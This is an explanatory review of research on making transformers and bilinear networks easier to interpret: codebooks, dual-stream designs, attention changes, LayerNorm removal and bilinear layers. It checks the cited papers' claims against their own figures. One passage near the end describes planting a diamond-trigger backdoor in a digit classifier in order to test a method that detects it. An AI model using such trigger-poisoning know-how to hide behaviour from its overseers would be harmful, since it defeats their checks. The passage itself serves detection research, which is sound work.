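To test whether codes correspond to features, Tamkin and colleagues used data with known features, generated by a finite-state machine. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Theirs has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and moves from each to one of 10 others with equal probability. A four-layer transformer receives the sequence one digit at a time and predicts the next digit, so it has to combine two digits to identify the current state.

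| Where the codebooks are | Codes chosen at a time | Loss | Valid moves in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.179 | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 1.180 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 1 | 1.269 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 16 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 128 | 1.178 | 95.8% |

They studied the network in the third row, which chooses one code at a time everywhere. In its later MLP layers, they found codes for individual states and codes for a state followed by a particular digit. There are 686 such combinations of state and digit, far more than the 128 neurons they count in a layer. When a state's code was active, the network was in that state 97.1% of the time on average. For the best neuron for the same state, with its threshold set to detect the state equally often, the figure was 70.5%.

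The codes also affect the output. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the MLP codes for one state with those for another, the network's predictions nearly matched those for the new state. Changing the codes in only one MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect, so several MLP layers seem to store the state together.

This is good evidence that the codes carry the state, but the network they examined performs worst of those in the table, and more than a third of its moves break the machine's rules. The version with 128 codes at a time performs about as well as the original network, but a single code no longer determines what a layer writes, so a person would have to interpret combinations of codes.

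### Several meanings in one code

Even when a layer uses one code at a time, that code can stand for several things. In the first MLP layer, nearly every code that Tamkin and colleagues checked was specific to one state, or to one state and digit, but in later layers states increasingly shared codes. The last MLP layer used only 247 of its 10,000 codes, too few to give each of the 686 combinations its own. A larger codebook, which Tamkin and colleagues suggest might reduce sharing, seems unlikely to be enough here because the layer left most of its existing codes unused.

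States that share a code tend to lead to similar predictions for the next digit. By the last layer, the network only has to predict that digit, so it no longer has to represent which state it is in. When the grouped states really do have the same effect, one could say that their code has a single meaning, "the next digit is probably one of these", although this does not match the categories the researchers were looking for. But Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron example showed that a network can also lower its loss by grouping features that call for *different* predictions, and a discrete code does not prevent this.

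Codebooks worsen a language model's predictions and slow its text generation. Tamkin and colleagues added them to the attention heads of a 410-million-parameter model, choosing eight codes at a time, and trained it on Wikipedia articles. Its loss was 2.74, compared with 2.41 for the same model without codebooks and 2.72 for an ordinary 160-million-parameter model. Choosing 64 codes reduced the loss to 2.55. The codebooks also roughly halved the 410-million-parameter model's generation speed, even with a fast search method.

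Some of the codes in these models respond to a topic, and activating them steers the text towards it. In a small model trained on children's stories, activating eight "dragon" codes raised the share of stories that mention dragons from 2.5% to 65%. Tamkin and colleagues did not trace how later layers use such codes. Where a code is active can also be misleading. One code for fighting is active on the word "the" before "quarrel" but not on "quarrel" itself, perhaps because the network stores information on nearby tokens.

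### Two streams and limited mixing

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) keeps continuous activations and splits the residual stream into two vectors. The token stream starts as the token's embedding, and only attention writes to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only MLP layers write to it. Attention heads copy content only from the token stream, but they compute their attention weights from the sum of both streams. An MLP layer can therefore change which tokens a later head attends to, but cannot directly change the content that head copies. MLP layers also read the sum, so the context stream can contain information from the token stream.

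The design also divides each stream into channels, one for each attention head, and limits how they mix. Suppose there are two channels with two numbers each, (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂). The options differ in what the new value of a₁ can depend on:

| Mixing | New a₁ depends on | Weights for 8 channels of 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | a₁, unchanged | 0 |
| Independent | a₁ and a₂ | 32,768 |
| Kronecker | a₁ and b₁ | 64 |
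| Dense | All four | 262,144 |

In Kronecker mixing, a single weight controls how much of one channel goes into another, and it applies to every number in the channel. With six heads, a 6 × 6 table of weights describes all the mixing. Independent mixing can also swap a₁ and a₂, which Kronecker mixing cannot do. Kerce and Fox's equations therefore do not support their claim that Kronecker mixing can do everything independent mixing can.

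They trained small models on school materials and measured the loss on held-out text:

| Mixing in attention | Mixing in MLP layers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 |

Kerce and Fox recommend the second option and report that it raises the loss by 2.5%. That figure leaves out the effect of dividing the stream, because all four models already have two streams. In a separate comparison with Kronecker mixing, dividing the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3.5%. If the two increases compound, the recommended design's loss is about 6% higher than a standard transformer's. The design also lets the MLP layers mix all the channels, so it keeps them apart much less than you would expect from its attention layers alone. Even in the most restricted model, the queries and keys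 can draw on every channel.

### Separated circuits or understood ones

The evidence so far shows only that the two streams do different things. Removing the token stream from a trained model raised its loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. The first result is expected, since each token's identity enters the network through the token stream. When Kerce and Fox instead replaced the token stream with the embeddings of random tokens, the loss rose by 28%, less than when they removed it. Yet they write that the replacement did more damage than removal, and conclude that the model relies on specific learned structure.

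Another experiment multiplied the attention scores by up to 16, so that each head attended almost entirely to one token. The loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% with dense mixing and 27% with independent mixing in attention. Kerce and Fox take the lack of a collapse as a sign that the models had learned discrete algorithms. But the model with dense mixing didn't collapse either, and the one with the most isolated heads had the largest rise in loss, so the result is little evidence for separating the channels. A model can also tolerate sharper attention without following any algorithm that a person could write down.

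The most promising evidence concerns individual heads. With independent mixing in attention, one head attended most strongly to the right noun for a pronoun or description in 48.3% of cases, compared with 25–30% for heads in the dense model. This suggests that the head has specialised, though it still misses the right noun more than half the time, and nobody tested whether the model's predictions depend on this head.

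The Kronecker tables show which heads pass information to one another, including one head that exchanges information with many others. Kerce and Fox suggest that such connections let heads compensate for each other's mistakes when attention becomes sharper. They do not report testing this by blocking any connections, and they leave the question of which heads carry out which operations to future work.

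## Changes to attention and normalisation

An induction head, like the second head in Friedman and colleagues' two-head program, copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. It normally relies on a head in an earlier layer, but a small change to attention lets a single head perform the whole task.

### Mixing each key with the one before it

In an ordinary one-layer model, the key at a position can't depend on the token before it, so a head can find an earlier "red" but not the word that came after it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, replaced each key with a mixture of two:

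k′_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, and each head has its own trainable number s between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its own key.

Suppose the text so far is "the red fox ran red", and the query at the last word scores 10 against the key for "red" and 0 against every other key. If s is 0.1, the scores are:

| | the | red | fox | ran | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
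| Ordinary keys | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed keys | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

With ordinary keys, the head divides its attention between the two copies of "red", but with mixed keys it puts 99.9% of its attention on "fox", the word it should copy.

To measure the effect, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. Early in training, ordinary models with two or more layers suddenly get better at using earlier text, and induction heads appear at the same time. The gap between the two losses then stays at about 0.4. Ordinary one-layer models never improve this way, but one-layer models with mixed keys did, and deeper models with mixed keys improved earlier than ordinary ones.

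The experiment was designed to test whether induction heads cause the improvement, and Olsson and colleagues consider it medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. It also shows that a small architectural change can reduce the number of steps a circuit needs. But they did not test whether the rest of the network becomes easier to interpret. It might become harder, because a key that mixes two tokens is more complicated than a key for one. However, any head can avoid the mixing by setting s close to 1.

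### Sharing keys and values between heads

In standard attention, every head computes its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values but keep separate queries. Engineers adopted it to save memory, because a model generating text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, claims that this also concentrates circuits in fewer heads. The study compares three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped kind. In one task, the model has to continue "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". Another uses repeated random tokens, which an induction head can predict, and a third asks for simple facts. Venkatesh removed heads one by one, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%:

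| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeated tokens | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The smallest Pythia model could not do the task with repeated tokens in the first place, so its result there means nothing.

The two columns also count different things. Removing a shared set of values in a Qwen model disables every head that uses it, six in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two. In each Qwen model, the five most important heads for the name task all belong to one group, as one would expect if Venkatesh had removed the same values five times.

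If we count disabled heads instead of removals, one removal in Qwen counts as six or seven, which is more than the total for Pythia on the name task. Six removals could disable up to 36 or 42 heads, compared with 22 and 28 for Pythia on repeated tokens. The difference is still large only for the facts. Even there, four removals were enough for the largest Pythia model when Venkatesh tested it on all the facts it could recall, instead of those that all three Pythia models could recall.

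Another problem is that in the two larger Qwen models, the same group of heads in the first attention layer matters most for both names and facts. Removing this group may damage something that most tasks depend on, in which case it is not a circuit for either task. As a control, Venkatesh removed a head from a middle layer, which did no harm. Removing a different group from the first layer would have been a better control.

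Even with a fair count, the comparison could not isolate the effect of attention type. The six models come from two families, and every Pythia model uses one type while every Qwen model uses the other. The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and they received differently worded prompts for the facts. Model size is a less likely explanation, because the gap appears in both small and large models. Venkatesh acknowledges the differences in training but considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation.

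S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, studied a 114-million-parameter model that takes sharing further, with all the heads in a layer deriving their keys and values mainly from one vector of 128 numbers. They found five induction heads, all in the same layer, and suggest that the shared vector may be the cause. This evidence is similarly weak, because they trained no ordinary model for comparison and these heads put at most a quarter of their attention on the tokens that an induction head should attend to.

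A proper test would train two models that differ only in their attention and compare their circuits. This seems feasible, since *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025) describes training models with standard attention and models with grouped-query attention on the same 100 billion tokens. Their losses were almost equal, at 1.795 and 1.801 respectively, but the experiment did not examine circuits.

### Smaller choices in the weight-sparse models

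The models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* contain several less common components besides their zeros. The evidence for these components varies:

| Component | Reported test | Reason to think it helps readability |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sinks | Loss barely changes | The team found the attention circuits "cleaner" |
| Heads with 16 dimensions | Several sizes compared | The team's anecdotal impression |
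| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | None | An argument about zeros |
| Table for pairs of tokens | Loss falls | Each entry has an obvious meaning |
| No positional embeddings | Loss barely changes | None; earlier models that had them seemed clearer |

An attention sink solves a problem with the softmax, which makes a head's shares of attention add up to 1. A head that finds nothing relevant still has to attend to something, and whatever it copies is noise. The sink adds a learned number b to the softmax, so that position j gets the share

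e^(s_j) / (e^b + Σ e^(s_k))

where s_j is the score of position j and the sum runs over all the positions the head can see. Suppose b is 5. If twenty tokens all score 0, they get only 20 / (20 + 148), or 12%, of the attention between them, and the head outputs little. If one of them scores 9 instead, it gets 98%. The bracket-counting circuit uses a sink this way, as a threshold. But the circuit that closes quotation marks comes from a model without sinks, so an attention step can be readable without one.

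Each head in these models has 16 dimensions, compared with 64 in GPT-2. All the dimensions of a head share one attention pattern, so a large head moves many pieces of information from the same positions, even if they are unrelated. This could explain why small heads seemed more monosemantic to Gao and colleagues. But small heads use the hardware less efficiently.

RMSNorm keeps zero activations at zero, while LayerNorm generally doesn't because it also subtracts the average. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0, 0), but LayerNorm gives (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), which would make inactive channels of the residual stream look active. Subtracting the average also makes each channel depend on all the others, so folding this subtraction into the next weight matrix would make many of its zero weights nonzero. These are convincing reasons to use RMSNorm in sparse models, but they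 don't show how much worse the models' circuits would be with LayerNorm.

Positional embeddings give a transformer each token's position. Most of the sparse models have none, but they can still get some information about order because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In some heads, for example, the keys grow steadily through the text, so the head attends more to recent tokens. The team's earlier models stored learned position vectors in separate channels that the layers could read but not change. The team says this made the activations inside attention heads sparser and easier to interpret, so the models used in most experiments may be slightly harder to interpret.

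A test that varied how many activations each layer keeps was more informative because it measured both circuit size and loss. Adding some activation sparsity to the sparse weights improved the trade-off between size and loss, but adding too much made it worse. Gao and colleagues warn that many of their experiments used slightly different settings, which makes it difficult to compare numbers across experiments.

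### Why normalisation hides a component's contribution

Both kinds of normalisation divide the residual stream by its size, which makes it hard to tell what any one component contributes to the output. The stream is a sum, so without normalisation, multiplying a head's output by the unembedding matrix would show how much the head raised or lowered each token's score, or logit. This method is called direct logit attribution.

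Suppose that one head writes (3, 0) to the stream and a second head writes (0, 4). Normalisation divides the total by its length, and the first coordinate of the result is the score of some token. The total is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Direct logit attribution treats the length as fixed at 5, so it attributes 0.6 to the first head and nothing to the second. But if the second head had written nothing, the total would have been (3, 0), with length 3, and the score would have been 1, so the second head lowered the score by 0.4 even though it wrote nothing in the token's direction.

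The same thing happens wherever a layer reads from the stream, so almost every component affects almost every later one through the divisor. Researchers often deal with this by holding the divisor fixed, as Drori did during pruning. This approximation could hide an important part of the computation. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, cites work on toy networks in which LayerNorm was the only nonlinearity, so it must have done some of the computation.

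### Removing LayerNorm after training

Heimersheim replaced the divisor in each LayerNorm of the pretrained GPT-2 Small with a fixed value, its average over a sample of text, and then trained the model further. The divisor varies little from token to token, except at the start of a text and at the end-of-text token. He handled these two cases separately until near the end of this training.

Replacing all the divisors at once broke the model beyond repair. He therefore replaced them one at a time, with a little training after each step. He started with the MLP layers, then moved to the attention layers and finally to the LayerNorm before the unembedding. The process used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one graphics processor.

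The best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used for the extra training, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On another collection, the Pile, the losses were 2.900 without LayerNorm and 2.850 with it. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

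Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. To keep training stable, they added a penalty for differences in the size of the stream between token positions. Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by these amounts:

| GPT-2 model | OpenWebText, compared with the retrained model | Filtered Pile, compared with the retrained model | Filtered Pile, compared with the original |
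|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Large | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| XL | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

The retrained models kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of extra training. For GPT-2 Large, nearly all of the increase on the Pile comes from the extra training rather than removing LayerNorm. Training for longer did not close the remaining gap, so LayerNorm seems to give a small, lasting benefit.

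The Pile figures leave out any text containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters. Without this filter, removing LayerNorm raised GPT-2 XL's average loss from 2.44 to 130. The median loss stayed close to the original model's, so a few sequences must have caused nearly all of the increase. LayerNorm may have been protecting the model from extreme activations on unfamiliar input.

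### What became easier to analyse

Removing LayerNorm makes direct logit attribution exact, because the path from the residual stream to the logits becomes linear. In the original GPT-2 Small, the method's estimates for attention heads were off by an average of 49% of the size of the true effects. The error was 58% in the retrained model that kept LayerNorm and zero in the model without it.

Baroni and colleagues expected removing LayerNorm to improve attribution patching as well. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt, which takes much less computation than making every replacement. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for many of the method's errors. But on 480 prompts of the kind Venkatesh used for names, the estimates were no better without LayerNorm, so the errors probably come from the other nonlinearities, in the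 attention and MLP layers.

Removing LayerNorm also disabled GPT-2's "confidence neurons", a few neurons in the last MLP layer that have large output weights but affect all the token scores about equally. These neurons make the residual stream larger, which increases the final LayerNorm's divisor. This shrinks the differences between scores and makes the model less confident. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons with their averages raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. That model was also overconfident, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that disabling these neurons is only part of the reason.

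Removing LayerNorm also changed attention. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token grows to several times the length of the others, and many heads learn to use this token as an attention sink. Without LayerNorm, the vector's length stays ordinary, and the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falls from 55% to 45%. A circuit found in one of the new models might therefore work differently in the original GPT-2, or not exist there at all.

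We don't yet know whether circuits become smaller or more faithful without LayerNorm, and Baroni and colleagues leave the question to future work. People who study very small models can avoid the removal procedure by training without normalisation from the start, as Elhage and colleagues did with their attention-only transformers. Baroni and colleagues doubt that this would work for large models.

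## Layers whose computation can be read from the weights

After Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm, the remaining errors in attribution patching probably came from the nonlinearities in the attention and MLP layers. A designer can also remove or replace these nonlinearities, with the aim of making a network in which multiplying weight matrices gives the exact effect of the inputs on the outputs, without running any examples.

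The computation of two consecutive linear layers can be read from their weights. If the first multiplies its input by W₁ and the second by W₂, the product W₂W₁ contains the effect of every input on every output. With a ReLU between the layers, no single matrix contains these effects, because an input's effect depends on which neurons are active. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), raising x₁ from 0 to 1 has no effect when x₂ is 0, but raises the output from 0 to 1 when x₂ is 1. A layer of 100 ReLU neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons, each with its own matrix.

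### Transformers with only attention

The simplest solution is to leave out the MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues did this in their attention-only transformers. The two tables that describe each head are products of matrices. W_E is the embedding matrix, W_U the unembedding matrix, and W_Q and W_K compute the queries and keys:

QK circuit: W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV circuit: W_U W_O W_V W_E

The QK circuit is the table of attention scores, which determines where the head attends. The OV circuit is the table of effects on the next token, which determines what the head copies.

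In a model with one layer, the scores for the next token after position i are then a sum of paths:

W_U W_E t_i + Σ A_ij W_U W_O W_V W_E t_j

Here t_j is a list with a 1 for the token at position j and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The sum runs over all heads and all positions j, and each head has its own A, W_O and W_V. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can only represent which tokens tend to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The formula ignores biases, LayerNorm and the positions of the tokens. It still contains the softmax that produces the shares A_ij, but once these shares are fixed, the result is a linear function of the tokens.

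The two tables explain some odd mistakes. Suppose a head attends from "in" and from "at" back to an earlier "keep", and attending to "keep" raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". This makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, as it should. But the OV circuit doesn't depend on the current token, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights.

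They also tried to summarise the tables using eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue in the OV circuit means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises its own scores, which is a form of copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copy. The measure is imperfect, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens the head attends to.

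Adding layers multiplies the paths, because a later head can move information that an earlier head has moved. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 paths through one layer, 169 through two and 2,197 through three. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the paths through two heads had little effect on the loss. But the first layer also affects where the second layer attends, which is how induction heads work. This makes the formula for the second layer's attention scores more complicated.

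Leaving out MLP layers is a major limitation, because they contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and many attention heads interact with them. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect that less than a third of a standard model's parameters can be understood without considering the MLP layers.

### Multiplying two readings of the input

A bilinear layer keeps the MLP layer but replaces its activation function with multiplication. It computes two lists of numbers from the same input and multiplies them entry by entry:

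g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Another matrix then projects the result back down, as in an ordinary MLP layer. This layer is the same as the gated layer in models like Llama, except that it omits the activation function those models apply to one of the two lists.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show how to analyse such a layer. If w and v are the rows of W and V that belong to one neuron, the neuron's output is

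(w · x)(v · x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x = xᵀBx

The entry B_ij is the weight on the product x_i x_j, so the output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. Each output of the whole layer is a weighted sum of neurons, and its matrix B is the same weighted sum of the neurons' matrices. Once this matrix is computed, the formula for the output no longer includes individual neurons, so it doesn't matter whether they are polysemantic.

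Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same, only the sum of B₁₂ and B₂₁ affects the output. One can therefore replace B with the symmetric matrix (B + Bᵀ)/2. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i, and one can choose eigenvectors e_i of length 1 at right angles to one another. The output is then

xᵀBx = Σ λ_i (e_i · x)²

Each eigenvector contributes separately, with no products between different eigenvectors.

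For example, take a neuron with w = (2, 1) and v = (1, 2). Its matrix has the rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), and the symmetric version has the rows (2, 2.5) and (2.5, 2). Multiplying the symmetric matrix by (1, 1) gives (4.5, 4.5), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4.5. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−0.5, 0.5), so the other eigenvalue is −0.5. After scaling the eigenvectors to length 1, the output is

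4.5 × (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − 0.5 × (x₁ − x₂)²/2

| Input | First term | Second term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The first eigenvector alone gives a fair approximation, so a few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues may be enough to describe a layer. The second and last rows show that reversing the sign of the whole input leaves the output of these layers unchanged. Adding biases removes this restriction.

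### Eigenvectors that look like digits

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They computed the eigenvectors for each class and projected them back onto the pixels to view them as pictures. The strongest positive eigenvector for a digit resembled the digit or one of its characteristic strokes. For the digit 5, two eigenvectors detected the top stroke in slightly different places, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret, but generally detected signs of other digits. For clothes, the eigenvectors detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

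Each digit had 512 eigenvalues, most of them close to zero, and keeping only a few eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors were also fairly stable across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between networks of the same size.

These pictures depended on random noise added to the training images as well as on the architecture. Without the noise, the eigenvectors were concentrated on a few outlying pixels, which suggests overfitting. The weights were still just as easy to analyse, but the results were less meaningful.

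Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task whose answer they knew, taken from an interpretability challenge. The network must output "true" if an image resembles either a hidden target (a particular picture of a 1) or the target's negative. People who had solved the challenge on the original network needed the dataset and a hint. The researchers trained a bilinear network on this task and found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target. The method succeeded, but the task suits it unusually well. Squaring the overlap with a single pattern gives a high value for both the pattern and its negative, so one eigenvector is nearly the whole solution.

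The researchers also used the eigenvectors to build adversarial masks, patterns that make the network misclassify an image when added to it. Eigenvectors of different digits can overlap, so adding one for the digit 3 might also activate eigenvectors for other digits. To avoid this, they used a matrix called the pseudoinverse to find a pattern that activates only the chosen eigenvector in a set of ten. The resulting mask does not look like a 3, but it lowered accuracy much more than the same mask with its pixels shuffled, and it made the network answer "3" more often. For a network trained without noise, a mask on just the outer edge of the image was enough to cause misclassifications.

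The researchers built these masks without running the network or using any images. Other methods can fool ordinary networks too, but here the researchers predicted the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs from the weights alone. Such a prediction is better evidence of understanding than a picture that looks like a digit.

### A negation circuit in a language model

Each output direction of a one-layer classifier stands for a class, but it is unclear which directions in the middle of a language model mean anything. Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to find meaningful ones, so their analysis depends on a sample of text as well as on the weights.

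In a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLP layers, trained on simple children's stories, one output feature is active on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words like "good" more likely. Its largest weights are on products of a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature, and either feature alone has little effect. The circuit therefore works roughly like an AND gate, turning "not" and an expected "bad" into "good".

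The feature's matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66. This is what one would expect from a circuit that multiplies two things, because

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

If only one of the two inputs is active, the two squares cancel. If both are equally active, the second square is zero and the first remains.

The approximation from these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation when the feature is active. This leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, although the approximation is better for strong activations. The researchers say they picked this circuit by hand. They also say a similar circuit would be harder to find in an ordinary MLP layer, but they don't report trying to find one.

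Across three language models, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with an output feature, and two gave most features a correlation above 0.75. However, the result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one model, the researchers trained five autoencoders for different lengths of time and approximated their features with two eigenvectors:

| Relative training time | Error of the autoencoder | Average correlation |
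|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The language model's weights were the same in every row. So a feature may look complicated because the autoencoder found a poor direction, even if the autoencoder's error is almost as low as a better autoencoder's.

### What bilinear layers cost

Pearce and colleagues compared six-layer language models with bilinear layers and two standard kinds of gated layer. ReGLU uses a ReLU on one of the two lists, and SwiGLU, the most common choice in recent models, uses a smoother function:

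| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but each SwiGLU step took longer, so the two models reached about the same loss in the same training time. Faster code for SwiGLU could change this. The extra training that a bilinear model needs is tiny compared with the extra compute that weight-sparse transformers need.

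It may also be possible to convert an existing SwiGLU model to bilinear layers. SwiGLU's activation function is x · sigmoid(βx), usually with β = 1. If β is 0, the sigmoid is always one half and the function becomes linear, which makes the layer bilinear. The researchers trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 120 million tokens while gradually lowering β to 0, then on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training with β unchanged. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), also reports that a converted model reached the loss expected of a model that was bilinear from the start.

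### Stacking the layers

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) stacks bilinear layers into a deep network called a χ-net. One layer multiplies pairs of inputs, a second multiplies pairs of those products, and so on, so L layers can multiply up to 2^L inputs together. A constant input of 1 lets the network also use products of fewer inputs.

Analysing each layer separately can be misleading, because a layer's outputs may vary strongly in a direction that later layers don't use. Dooms and colleagues therefore developed a method that considers the whole network. It starts at the input and rewrites each layer so that its outputs lie along perpendicular directions of equal scale, moving any remaining stretching into the next layer. Working backwards from the output, it then calculates how much each direction between two layers matters to the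 final result. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix become the new axes, ranked by importance. Only the last step, deleting the least important axes, changes what the network computes.

The method uses the same freedom that makes the axes of an ordinary residual stream arbitrary to choose axes that are easier to read.

The researchers applied the new method to a three-layer network that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers. They could delete about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. When they judged each layer separately, the network seemed to use between 83 and 229 dimensions at each of the four points they measured. The new method reduced these numbers to between 2 and 13.

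It also showed that products with the constant made up about 90% of the size of the first two layers' weights. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so these layers mostly add up patterns from the image, and most of the multiplication between non-constant values happens in the third layer. The researchers could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels almost as if the network had only one layer, and they again found pictures of digits.

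They describe χ-nets as equal in accuracy to ordinary networks, but their own results show a consistent gap:

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A χ-net with four layers is only about as accurate as a ReLU network with two. Going from one bilinear layer to three improves accuracy by just 1.6 percentage points. The network was readable partly because it made so little use of its depth. Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that deeper models may involve complex interactions across layers, which would be harder to interpret fully.

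### Replacing the softmax as well

A transformer with bilinear MLP layers still has a softmax in its attention layers. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, describe a replacement for softmax attention called bilinear attention, in which each head computes two tables of attention scores and multiplies them entry by entry. Each score multiplies a query by a key, so multiplying two scores by a value gives products of five numbers from the residual stream. Apart from normalisation, the whole transformer is then a polynomial, meaning a sum of products of its inputs.

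Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, tested how much performance bilinear layers lose in models with about 500 million parameters, all trained to a loss of 3.0. Bilinear MLP layers did about as well as SwiGLU, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more training data than the standard one. But it also had about 10% more parameters, and smaller models did much worse with bilinear attention. Riggs suspects this is because the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention at that size. Allowing for such problems, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. The models normalise their queries and keys, so they are not quite polynomials.

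Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the polynomial form to compare two networks without any data. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine similarity between the networks' full lists of coefficients, after removing differences that don't affect the output. It is 1 only if the networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor. An efficient algorithm computes it layer by layer, without writing out the full lists.

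They tested it by putting a backdoor into a network that reads house numbers. During part of training, 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the corner and the label 9. The network learned to answer "9" to 96% of images with the diamond, and still got 81% of ordinary test images right. The researchers then measured how similar the saved versions of the network were to one another. They subtracted the average similarity between versions from before and after the backdoor from the average similarity between versions from the same period, so a higher number means a clearer change:

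| Comparison | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weights, compared directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last comparison is the clearest, but it requires knowing about the diamond in advance. Tensor similarity shows without that knowledge that the change mainly affects the digit 9. However, it requires a version of the network from before the backdoor, and it would not reveal the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than at finding the components responsible.

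### Too many terms to read

An exact formula can still be too long to understand. For a stack of bilinear layers with 256 inputs and a constant, the number of possible terms grows very quickly:

| Layers | Most inputs in one product | Possible terms for one output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33,153 |
| 2 | 4 | 186 million |
| 3 | 8 | 526 trillion |
| 4 | 16 | about 3 × 10²⁵ |

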